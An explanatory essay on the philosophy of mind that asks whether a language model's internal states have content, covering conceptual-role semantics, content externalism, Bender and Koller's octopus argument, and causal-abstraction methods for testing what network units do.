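# Conceptual role, content externalism and what an AI system's internal states are about

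## What it is for a state to have content

In the philosophy of mind, the content of a state is what the state is about and how it represents that thing as being. For example, the belief that it is raining in Lisbon is about the weather in Lisbon, and is true or false depending on that weather. A bruise, like a belief, has causes and effects, but it isn't about anything. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content. Conceptual-role semantics ties a state's content to the state's role in perception, reasoning and action, whereas content externalism ties it in part to the thinker's surroundings, history or community. Philosophers developed both views with humans in mind, but the same question now arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

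Suppose someone asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the capital of Spain, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, take this example from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever and ask whether the output is an English sentence with its ordinary meaning, and therefore true. They leave aside whether Claude itself means anything by it. One can also ask whether any state inside the model is about Madrid while it produces the sentence, and whether the model believes that Madrid is the capital, or believes anything at all.

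The answers can differ. A railway station sign that generates announcements from operating data displays meaningful sentences, many of them true, but nobody supposes that the sign has beliefs about trains. Stone and Stojnić also describe a doctor who means to remind a child of a school test but mistakenly sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly claim to have followed the message, although the doctor didn't have that test in mind. Stone and Stojnić conclude that meaning is "a low bar", which a text can clear with no mind behind it. Philosophers in the tradition of Paul Grice set the bar higher. They hold that words have meaning through a speaker's intention to affect an audience, so settling whether Claude's sentence has meaning requires first asking about Claude's intentions.

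A system's internal states may also have content even if the system doesn't believe or understand anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models have internal states that are about things in the world, but they make no claim about whether these models understand or know anything.

### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large system of connected numerical units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Before the network processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other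 tokens to a token's vector, drawing more from the more relevant ones. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". The values the units take during this process are called activations. Weights normally stay fixed after training, while the network computes new activations for every input.

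At the last layer the model yields a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The network computes the probability that each possible token comes next, given all the tokens before it. After "The capital of Spain is", the token for "Madrid" should have a high probability. The program picks a token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text, and runs the network on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

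Training sets the network's weights, and nobody writes in an entry for Madrid. In pretraining, engineers run the network on a body of text that often contains trillions of words. For each passage, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together. The resulting model continues texts plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so the engineers train it further on sample questions with good answers. People then rank alternative responses, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the kinds they rank higher. Developers also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

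Many current systems handle more than text. Vision-language models represent images and words in a single space of vectors, so a photograph and a fitting caption lie near each other. Developers also connect models to search engines, databases and other software, and some use them to control robots that have cameras and other sensors. An argument that assumes AI systems have only text to go on therefore doesn't apply to all of them.

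The fact that engineers train a network to predict tokens doesn't show that nothing inside it could be about a city. The argument that it does starts by inferring that predicting tokens is all the network does, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This inference ignores later training, which has other goals, and mistakes the criterion that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Natural selection shaped the eye by its contribution to survival and reproduction, but we still have to look inside the eye to learn how it works. Their point defeats this quick argument against content, but it doesn't show that the network's states are about anything.

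### Content, vehicle and reference

The physical or computational state that carries a content is its vehicle. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, explains why a neutral word is useful here: researchers can single out a burst of activity in a group of nerve cells, usually by its effects on later processing, and leave open what it is about or whether it is about anything. In the Madrid case, the natural candidate for the vehicle is a brief pattern of activations in a data centre. Its content, if it has any, concerns a city, and there is no reason to expect the pattern to resemble that city. Identifying the vehicle also does not settle which content it has. Many neuroscientists agree that place cells in the brain carry content, but they still have to explain why the cells represent places and not, in Martínez's example, days of the week.

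Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing or kind in the world that it picks out, such as the relation between "Madrid" and Madrid. Content includes more than reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates this with an example from W. V. Quine, in which "cordates" are animals with hearts and "renates" are animals with kidneys. If every animal with one organ also has the other, the two words apply to exactly the same animals. But John can believe the trivial claim that all cordates are cordates without having any opinion on the zoological claim that all cordates are renates. We would miss this difference if we described only which animals his concepts pick out.

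John's belief is a propositional attitude, a state directed at a proposition, which is something true or false. Hoping and fearing are also attitudes, and one person can hope for what another fears, so an attitude and its content can vary separately. Evidence that a machine's state has a certain content is therefore not yet evidence that the machine believes it. If a model is writing a story in which a schoolboy insists that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, some inner state may well carry the content that Barcelona is the capital, but it would be rash to conclude that the model believes it.

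### Why correlation is not enough

The simplest account of what fixes content would be causal. Martínez states it as a toy theory, which nobody has ever endorsed: a representation R has the content C if and only if C causes R. This fits one ordinary sense of "mean", in which smoke means fire and Colleen's spots mean that she has measles. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes, this natural sort of meaning leaves no room for falsity. If there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. By contrast, the sentence "Colleen has measles" and the corresponding thought keep their meaning even when Colleen is well.

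A theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, and the toy theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it, cannot. Suppose flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, and bees sometimes do. Intuitively, the state is about flies and is in error when a bee causes it. But on the toy theory its content is *fly or bee*, so the state is correct in both cases. Any mistake can be explained away like this, by adding its cause to the content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it also applies to neural networks. Suppose a pattern of activations appears when the input concerns Madrid and occasionally when it concerns Toledo. A researcher who has only this correlation cannot tell whether the pattern represents Madrid and is sometimes wrong, or represents *Madrid or Toledo* and is always right.

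A state's content is determinate when the facts select one interpretation over its rivals. Some rivals are disjunctions, and others come from the causal chain that leads to the state. When a person sees a dog, the dog causes an image on the retina and the image causes a state in the brain, so a causal theorist must explain why the state is about the dog and not the retinal image. The chain is longer for a language model trained on text. It runs from Madrid, through the people who know the city and what they write, to tokens and then activations. A state at the end of this chain could be about Madrid, the word "Madrid", or what people tend to write about Madrid. If most texts repeat a false figure for the city's population, a state that carries that figure is wrong about Madrid but right about what people write.

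Early repairs of the causal theory appealed to normal conditions. The number of rings in a stump gives the tree's age if the climate was normal, but after a severe drought the count can be wrong. Martínez objects that somebody has to say which conditions count as normal, and if scientists say it, they have only explained what the state represents for scientists. A more popular repair appeals to function. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, so it malfunctions when it fails to pump. Perhaps evolution or learning likewise gives an inner state the function of tracking one of its causes. Whether training gives a model's states such a function is a question for theories of inner representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that determine content from the rest without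 assuming content in the process.

### Describing meanings and explaining them

These disputes are about what gives a state its content, and they are easy to confuse with disputes about what the content is. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, distinguishes two projects called "semantics". Linguistic semantics describes what particular expressions mean and how their meanings combine, for example how the meaning of "John hopes angels exist" depends on that of "angels exist". Metaphysical semantics, more often called metasemantics, investigates what it is about a person that gives their words or thoughts any meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with the work of an anthropologist who has recorded a community's table manners and now wants to know what makes those rules, rather than others, the community's manners.

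Block holds that the two projects are largely independent, though they constrain each other somewhat. If a correct description of John's beliefs must distinguish cordates from renates, then a metasemantic theory that accounts only for reference is at best incomplete. The dispute over machines is almost entirely metasemantic. Two people can agree that "Madrid" refers to Madrid in English but disagree about whether the facts that give the word its reference in a Spaniard's letter also hold when a model prints it. Conceptual-role semantics and content externalism are both metasemantic views.

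### Meaning on loan

One metasemantic answer is that a state has content because people give it one, which would make the question easy. A mark on a mercury thermometer means twenty degrees because the makers engraved a Celsius scale. Had they engraved a Fahrenheit scale, the same height would have read sixty-eight. The mercury rises with the temperature whether or not anyone is looking, just as smoke accompanies fire, but a reading can be wrong only if people have given the height a meaning. People gave the sign "%" and the red octagon at a junction their meanings in a similar way. The philosopher John Searle thought that talk of what machines mean always refers to meaning people have given them, since "our tools are extensions of our purposes".

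The account fits older text-generating software well, because designers specified which data each sentence should express. Stone and Stojnić point out that it fits chatbots badly. No designer decided that a chatbot's output should mention Madrid, or which words should do so. Users can give the output meaning by reading it as English. But if the inner states also got their content only from being interpreted, what they are about would depend on who was inspecting them, and they could be wrong only by an inspector's standards.

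Alternatively, a state could have content regardless of who reads it, or whether anyone does. Thoughts seem to be like this: a person can think about percentages without any convention that assigns the thought its content. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the problem for AI with a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A system that knows no language receives a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. It can go from symbols to further symbols indefinitely but, it seems, never reach the things they stand for. A human reader can supply the connection, but then the meaning is the reader's. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the right causal and historical relations to the world could give a model's vectors a meaning of their own.

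They call meaning that doesn't depend on interpreters "intrinsic". The term can mislead, because such meaning may still depend on a great deal outside the system. For example, if Judy and Trudy are identical twins, nothing in a photograph of Judy itself makes it a picture of her rather than Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she stood in front of the camera, even if every viewer takes her for Trudy.

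Internalism is the view that the content of a thinker's states depends only on what is inside the thinker. Externalism is the view that, for at least some states, content depends in part on the thinker's environment, history or community. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* distinguishes this from vehicle externalism, the thesis that the vehicles of content can extend beyond the body, for instance into a notebook.) Both sides can accept that thoughts have their content without an interpreter's help. They disagree about whether two thinkers who are exactly alike inside must think the same thoughts, even if one of them lives on Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a different liquid fills the rivers and is called "water".

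## What conceptual-role semantics says

Conceptual-role semantics is the view that a state has its content because of its conceptual role, which consists of its actual and possible causes and effects in perception, reasoning and action. Someone who believes that it is raining in Lisbon will infer that the streets there are wet, pack an umbrella if she is about to fly there, and drop the belief if a friend in Lisbon reports sunshine. A state that would do nothing of this kind in any circumstances would not be the belief that it is raining in Lisbon.

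A mental state's conceptual role includes only some of its causes and effects. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares it to the culinary role of herring, which covers how herring figure in human dining but not what herring themselves eat. Conceptual role likewise leaves out effects that bypass reasoning, such as any boost that happy thoughts give to the immune system. Proponents have to draw this line without appealing to what the states mean, since otherwise they would assume the content they want to explain. Block calls the task "daunting", but no more so than the one facing causal theories of reference.

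One argument for the view is an objection to simple causal theories. A device could light up in front of every red object without having the concept of red. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars, Gilbert Harman and Robert Brandom all make this point. A person who has the concept also knows that red things are coloured and that a thing red all over isn't blue. If such inferences are part of what makes it the concept of red, responding to red things is not enough to have the concept.

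The view descends from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sellars with first giving inference the central place, but Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, credits Rudolf Carnap's work of the 1930s and describes Sellars's first paper on the subject as largely a response to it. From the 1970s on, Harman, Hartry Field and Ned Block developed the view and extended it from the public use of words to the use of symbols inside a brain or computer.

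### Harman's four claims

The fullest short statement of the view comes from Harman, in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*. He makes four claims:

1. The contents of the concepts and thoughts that people can use an expression to express determine its meaning.
2. The way a thought is built out of concepts determines the thought's content.
3. A concept's functional role in a person's psychology determines the concept's content.
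4. This role includes relations to things in the world, including past and future things.

The first claim is that thought is more basic than language. Harman distinguishes using symbols to communicate from using them to calculate, as when someone adds a column of figures. He takes calculation to be the basic use and treats concepts as symbols in an inner "language of thought".

The second and third claims together explain how a thought can have content without a regular role of its own. Harman's example is the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola. Hardly anyone has had this belief, so it has no established use in anyone's thinking. Its content comes from the concepts in it, which have regular uses in other thoughts. The fourth claim is the most disputed, because several other proponents count only what happens inside the thinker as part of a conceptual role.

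Someone could accept that content requires a role but deny the third claim, so Block separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a state has some content or other because it plays a certain role in a creature's psychology. The strong thesis adds that the role fixes which content the state has. The weak thesis explains why "cat" means something and the nonsense word "glurg" doesn't, but only the strong thesis explains why "cat" doesn't mean what "dog" means.

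Even the weak thesis bears on whether machines can understand. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but produces sensible Chinese answers by following rules for manipulating symbols. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since the man runs one and still doesn't understand Chinese. Block replies that the man plays the part of a computer's central processor, and nobody should expect the processor alone to understand. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, including the parts responsible for perception, reasoning and decisions. This reply doesn't establish that any existing program has the right organisation. It also doesn't explain what a given symbol in such a system means, which requires the strong thesis.

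### The role of "and"

The strong thesis is most plausible for logical words. The meaning of "and" seems to consist in three simple inferences, one that introduces the word and two that eliminate it:

- Introduction: from P and Q as separate premises, infer "P and Q".
- Elimination: from "P and Q", infer P.
- Elimination: from "P and Q", infer Q.

Suppose a stranger joins pairs of sentences with an unfamiliar symbol. She accepts the compound whenever she accepts both parts, and she infers each part from the compound. We would translate her symbol as "and", whatever it looks like. Harman requires only that she be strongly disposed to accept the compound when she accepts both parts and considers the question, unless she gives up one of the parts.

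This description assumes a person who already reasons. Piantadosi (2021), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, asks how a physical system could acquire such roles when none of its parts carries a label such as AND. He points out that even a computer's symbols get their meaning only from how the machine processes them. In a common five-digit code, for example, 11011 stands for −5, and adding 1 yields 11100, which stands for −4. Somebody who found 11011 in an alien computer could not tell what it meant without learning how the machine's operations use it.

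His answer uses Church encoding, a technique that takes its name from the logician Alonzo Church. To Church-encode one system in another is to build expressions in the second that interact in the same pattern as the elements of the first. Piantadosi works in combinatory logic, a formal system with two basic symbols. *A Structural Approach to Reversible Computation* (2011) sets out the rules for them, which amount to the following instructions for rewriting:

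K x y → x

S x y z → x z (y z)

Here x, y and z can be any expressions. The first rule keeps the expression just after K and deletes the next one. The second copies z and regroups the expressions. Neither rule mentions truth or logic, and any two marks could replace the letters K and S.

Now let K play the part of TRUE and (S K) the part of FALSE. K a b becomes a, whereas S K a b becomes K b (a b) and then b, so TRUE keeps the first of two expressions and FALSE keeps the second. The following expression can then play the part of AND:

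S S (K (K (S K)))

If we write x and y after it and apply the rules, we get:

S S (K (K (S K))) x y

→ S x (K (K (S K)) x) y

→ S x (K (S K)) y

→ x y (K (S K) y)

→ x y (S K)

When x is K, the last line becomes y. When x is (S K), it becomes (S K). There are therefore four possible cases:

| x | y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K | K | K |
| K | (S K) | (S K) |
| (S K) | K | (S K) |
| (S K) | (S K) | (S K) |

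The result is TRUE only if both inputs are TRUE, as the truth table for "and" requires. None of the system's basic parts is a symbol for conjunction, and the rules only copy, delete and regroup.

An expression has such a role only in combination with others. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey, describes another encoding, in which K is FALSE, (K K) is TRUE and S S (K (K K)) behaves as OR. In the first encoding, where K is TRUE and (S K) is FALSE, the same expression behaves as "if … then".

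The table fits "or" as well as "and", because its four lines become the truth table for "or" if we read K as FALSE and (S K) as TRUE. The introduction and elimination rules remove this ambiguity, because they concern what a thinker accepts. If a system accepts the sentences with the value K, it will accept the compound only when it accepts both parts, so the compound is a conjunction. If it instead accepts those with the value (S K), it will accept the compound whenever it accepts either part, so the compound is a disjunction. The role of "and" therefore includes what the system does with a result. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, suggest that training could lead a neural network to encode conceptual roles in this way.

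### Terms that people learn together

Logical words may make the theory look more plausible than it is. Block acknowledges the objection that they are a poor model for concepts in general, since most concepts pick out things in the world. Logical words are also unusual because each has a short list of rules. Scientific terms are harder to account for, because people often learn several at once and understand each partly through the others.

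Block recalls that his first physics course introduced "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" more or less together. He learned how the terms relate to one another and, above all, how to get the right numbers when solving problems, but he never learned definitions of them in words he already knew. The equation f = ma, for example, relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them.

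Block's account also answers an argument by Jerry Fodor, a leading critic of conceptual-role semantics. Fodor argued that people can learn a word only by learning its definition, but that very few words have definitions in simpler terms. He concluded that people must have most of their concepts from birth, which would include the concept of a zipper. Block rejects the first premise, arguing that someone can learn a word by learning to use it.

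The philosopher David Lewis, building on work by Frank Ramsey, showed how to define a group of terms all at once by their places in a theory. Take a miniature theory of mechanics in which "force", "mass" and "acceleration" are the new terms, and we already understand the rest:

1. A body's acceleration is the rate at which its velocity changes.
2. A given spring, stretched to a given length, exerts the same force on any body attached to it.
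3. The standard kilogram has a mass of one.
4. The force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration.

Call the conjunction of these four statements T(force, mass, acceleration). The first step is to replace the new terms with variables and state that something satisfies the result, which gives the theory's Ramsey sentence:

∃x ∃y ∃z T(x, y, z)

In words, there are three quantities x, y and z such that z is the rate at which a body's velocity changes, a given spring at a given length exerts the same x on any body, the standard kilogram has a y of one, and x equals y times z. This sentence contains none of the new terms. Lewis then supposes that exactly one triple of quantities satisfies it. Force is then the first member of that triple, mass the second and acceleration the third.

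A calculation shows how the statements jointly fix the quantities. Suppose that, on a frictionless surface, a stretched spring gives the standard kilogram an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and gives a brick an acceleration of 1. By the third and fourth statements, the force on the kilogram is 1 × 2 = 2. By the second, the force on the brick is also 2, so its mass is 2 ÷ 1 = 2 kilograms. The fourth statement alone would not fix these values, because it would still be true if we doubled every force and every mass.

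The method shows precisely how terms can depend on one another without vicious circularity. It also qualifies Block's claim that such terms can't be defined outside their circle. We can define them from outside if we use the whole theory and it connects them with words we already understand, such as "velocity" and "spring". Changing the theory then changes the definitions. Block makes a related point about phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. To understand the old theory, modern chemists have to learn how its terms worked together. They can't translate the terms one at a time, because nothing in modern chemistry has the role that "principle" had in the old theory.

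### Roles as conditional probabilities

Field gave the view a mathematical form in 1977. He described roles in terms of credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. P(A|C) is the credence a thinker gives to A on the supposition that C is true. Two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for a thinker if and only if

P(A|C) = P(B|C) for every sentence C.

Consider a cook who has never heard that table salt is sodium chloride. Let A be "This jar contains table salt", B "This jar contains sodium chloride" and C "This jar comes from the kitchen". Her credence in C is 0.5, her credence in A and C together is 0.45, and her credence in B and C together is 0.05. To find the conditional credences, we divide by her credence in C:

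P(A|C) = 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9

P(B|C) = 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1

If the two figures differ for even one C, the sentences have different roles for her, even though they are about the same substance. For a chemist who is certain that table salt is sodium chloride, the two figures are equal for every C to which he gives some credence.

The criterion is strict because A and B can have the same role only if the thinker is certain that they are either both true or both false. If they have the same role, P(B|A) must equal P(A|A), which is 1, and P(A|B) must likewise be 1.

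Such certainty can also make the criterion too lenient. Suppose a zoologist is certain that Quine's cordates and renates, the animals with hearts and those with kidneys, are the same animals. Then "This is a cordate" and "This is a renate" pass the test for every C to which she gives some chance, even though they differ in content. To separate them, she would need conditional credences for suppositions to which she gives no chance, such as that some animal has a heart but no kidneys. The method used for the cook can't supply these, since it would divide by zero, so a defender of the criterion has to treat conditional credences as basic.

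Block has other reservations. He reports Harman's calculation that a thinker with thirty items of evidence would need about a billion conditional probabilities, which is far from how anyone reasons. He also argues that updating credences can't explain how people invent new hypotheses, although this is part of reasoning. Accepting claims based on credence alone can also conflict with the rules for "and". Suppose a person accepts any claim to which she gives a credence of at least 0.85. If P and Q are independent and she gives each a credence of 0.9, she accepts both but not "P and Q", because her credence in the conjunction is only 0.81. Harman rejects such a purely probabilistic rule of acceptance.

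Field's criterion does not apply directly to the conditional probabilities a language model computes, because those give the probability that a token comes next in a text, whereas a credence is a degree of belief that a sentence is true. The model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. "Either it is raining in Lisbon or it is not" will therefore get a very low probability, because few texts continue in exactly those words. Yet the sentence is a logical truth, and the philosopher Dietz, explaining Field's approach, mentions the standard requirement that a reasonable thinker give logical truths the highest degree of belief. Similarly, "Salt dissolves in water" may get a higher probability than "Sodium chloride dissolves in water" just because "salt" is the more common word.

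The conditions also differ. In P(A|C), the thinker supposes that C is true, whereas a model with C in its prompt computes what tends to follow C in a text, where C may be a lie told by a character in a story. A researcher could instead ask the model whether A is true, supposing C, and record the probability of the answer "Yes". This probability is closer to a credence, but it may change with the wording of the question, and the probabilities for A and its negation may not add up to one. Before applying Field's test to a model, a researcher needs independent reason to think that these probabilities, or some state inside the network, function as credences.

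### Choices that divide the view

Block describes conceptual-role semantics as "more of a framework for a theory than an actual theory". Proponents agree that roles matter but disagree about which roles matter and how.

Proponents disagree about whether a state's conceptual role is its content or only explains why it has that content. Chalmers takes the second position. On his account, the role of AND in inference makes it pick out conjunction, and this helps determine when a thought containing AND is true. Many other proponents treat roles and truth conditions as separate, and Chalmers says that Brandom rejects truth-conditional content altogether.

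Conceptual-role theorists must also choose how far the role extends. A short-arm role stops at the system's inputs and outputs, while a long-arm role also includes things in the world. The short-arm role of a language model's activation pattern would run from the tokens the model receives, through its other activations, to the probabilities it outputs. A long-arm role could run back through the training text to the people who wrote it, and from them to Madrid. Two thinkers who are exactly alike inside have the same short-arm roles even if one lives on Twin Earth, but their long-arm roles can differ.

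Harman defends long-arm roles, as his fourth claim requires. He thinks a concept is the concept of red partly because of its involvement in the perception of red things. Block prefers short-arm roles and leaves reference to a separate part of the theory. He objects with the case of a traveller from Earth who lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water". At that moment her word "water" is connected with the local liquid, so on Harman's view her message seems to be true. But Harman agrees that it is false, because her word still refers to the liquid on Earth. He replies that the role depends on the substance she refers to in normal circumstances. Block suspects that, with enough repairs of this kind, long-arm roles will contain an ordinary theory of reference under another name. Like the causal theories that appeal to normal conditions, Harman's approach therefore has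 to identify those conditions without assuming what the word refers to.

Proponents must also decide whether every inference contributes to an expression's meaning or only some do. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport counts an expression's role in the complete system of expressions, while Christopher Peacocke gives special status to inferences that a thinker finds compelling without further reasons.

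Finally, the role may consist of the inferences that thinkers do make or of those they ought to make. The first option gives a causal version. Some of its defenders count the transitions a person regularly makes, and others count those she is disposed to make in various circumstances. Both face a problem with habitual mistakes. Many gamblers expect black after a long run of red, although earlier spins don't affect the next one. If every such transition counted, their bad reasoning would help to determine what they mean by "likely", and it would be hard to say that they are wrong about what is likely.

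Brandom defends a normative version, on which content depends on the inferences a thinker ought to make or may make. Someone who calls an animal a vixen is committed to its being a mammal, even if she fails to notice this. On this view, she is mistaken about vixens but doesn't have a different concept. Normativists have to accept such norms as basic or explain where they come from, perhaps from the practices of a community.

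The choice between a causal and a normative version affects how anyone could find out what a machine's states are about. On a causal version, a researcher can investigate a state's role by altering the state and observing what changes. On a normative version, such an experiment could show that a model rarely passes from "vixen" to "mammal", but not whether the model itself falls short of a norm or only fails to meet its users' expectations.

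## Whether language models have the right conceptual roles

On a causal version of conceptual-role semantics, whether a language model has the same conceptual roles as people is an empirical question. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) try to answer a closely related question without looking inside any model. They argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because text doesn't contain what the system would have to learn.

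### The octopus argument

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a few sticks. She begs for help making a weapon, but O has no idea what she is asking for.

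The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms, such as strings of characters.
3. No learner can work out from forms alone what the forms are related to.
4. Therefore, a language model can't learn meaning from its training.

Bender and Koller use a working definition of meaning as the set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke, such as getting someone to open a window. The claim about training data is true by definition, because they call a system a language model only if it is trained only to predict strings. The argument therefore doesn't cover models that also learn from images. They also concede that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from reading-comprehension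 exercises, which specify how pieces of text are related. The human rankings that developers use to train chatbots may well add information of this kind.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that no learner can work out from forms alone what they are about. The support for this claim is mostly thought experiments. Besides the octopus, Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any program does when it runs, and then has to execute a program. They also mention that Dutch children who watch German television don't pick up German from it. But this is evidence about children, and a different kind of learner might learn more from the same material.

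A further difficulty with the Java example is that much of the code on GitHub includes tests that state which output a program should give for a certain input, so the text carries some information about what programs do. Bender and Koller answer that a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That assumes what they need to show, since their opponents think a good enough learner could learn to do this by itself.

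### Piantadosi and Hill's reply

Piantadosi and Hill object to the octopus story's assumption that reference gives words their meaning. They argue that reference isn't necessary for meaning, because people understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. They also argue that it isn't sufficient, because "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning although both refer to Venus.

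The reply extends to ordinary concrete words. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use stamps made of scent. These would all be stamps, roughly because people (or ants) pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mainly in its connections with concepts such as payment and delivery. For example, when credit cards came into use, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

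These examples are a stronger objection to Bender and Koller's octopus story than to their definition of meaning. Their definition allows communicative intents to be about bank accounts or a purely hypothetical world, so they can agree that a word without a referent has meaning. But the examples show that the octopus, O, may mean something by "coconut" even if it couldn't pick one out from a pile of fruit.

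The inference from these cases to the claim that meaning comes from conceptual role is less secure. Piantadosi and Hill show that roles would explain the cases, and they point to the theory's support in cognitive science. But they don't rule out that meaning requires both a role and a connection with the world, and their claims about language models are explicitly conditional on something like conceptual-role theory being correct. They also say that the right relations between concepts allow a person to determine what a word refers to, but that claim needs a separate argument.

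Piantadosi and Hill still treat reference as one optional part of a word's conceptual role. Like colour, it matters for some concepts and not for others. On this view, O has part of the role of "coconut" but lacks the part that involves how coconuts look, much as people had only part of the role of "water" before anyone knew its chemical composition. The two sides may then agree about everything O can do. Bender and Koller grant that models learn a useful but incomplete "reflection" of meaning, whereas Piantadosi and Hill would count what the models learn as part of meaning itself.

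Those who think language models have the right conceptual roles still have to explain how a model could acquire them from text. Church encoding shows that a system without built-in logical symbols can come to have the role of "and", but it doesn't show that learning to predict tokens gives a network that role. Their answer is that human thought produced the text, so the text preserves traces of the roles that concepts have in human thought. Similarly, a physicist can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them, and mathematicians have shown that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a record of one quantity over time.

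These analogies cast doubt on the claim that *no* learner could learn about anything beyond forms from forms alone. The analogies don't establish that a language model has done so, because the mathematical results hold only under certain conditions, and Piantadosi and Hill don't show that text meets them. Piantadosi and Hill conclude only that intuition is unreliable about what a learner can infer from text, and they treat the question as empirical.

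### Fluent output and similar geometry

Language models can extend stories and solve quantitative problems, which is some evidence that they have the right conceptual roles, but fluent text is easy to over-interpret. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People ordinarily hear coherent speech from creatures with minds, so they perceive a mind behind coherent text even when the text is insufficient evidence for one. Freire and colleagues add that this doesn't make every such attribution false, but the evidence has to come from something other than the impression the text makes.

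Early studies of the models' vectors provided another kind of evidence. For people who see colours, orange lies between red and yellow and far from blue. Piantadosi and Hill report that Abdou and colleagues (2021) recovered key features of this geometry from a model that had learned only from text. Patel and Pavlick then found that a few grounded examples, which connect words with what they stand for, were enough for language models to align their own structure with that of the real world. This makes sense if the models' vectors resemble an accurate map without place names, on which identifying a few towns is enough to locate the others. Piantadosi and Hill take the result to suggest that the models already had the right relations between the words.

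This gives some support to the claim that text preserves traces of more than text. But states can have a similar geometry without playing similar roles in inference. Distance is the same in both directions, whereas being scarlet implies being red but being red does not imply being scarlet. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors may be close even though the words exclude each other. Measuring the distances between a network's vectors also doesn't reveal whether later layers use those vectors. To find out, a researcher has to change a state and see what follows.

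### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe precisely what such an experiment would have to show. The researcher begins with an algorithm that a network might be running and pairs each of its variables with a group of the network's units. If interventions on those units have effects that match those of interventions on the paired variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

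In their example, a network receives four digits, each of them 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two digits match, then whether the last two match, and outputs Yes if the checks have the same result. Two units in the network correspond to the check on the first pair. With x₁ and x₂ for the first two digits, their values are:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both units are 0 if the digits match, and one of them is 1 if they differ. The researcher can now test the pairing with an interchange intervention:

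1. Run the network on 1, 0, 0, 0 and record the values of the two units, which are 1 and 0.
2. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0, where both units would normally be 0, but overwrite them with the recorded values.
3. Compare the output with what the algorithm would yield if its first check had failed.

Without the intervention, both pairs in 1, 1, 0, 0 match and the answer is Yes. With the first check changed to "no match" and the second left alone, the algorithm outputs No. If the network also outputs No, although its input still contains two matching pairs, then the two units are doing the work of the check. The full requirement is that network and algorithm agree in this way for every intervention in a specified set:

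τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω converts i into the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation means that we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or convert the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

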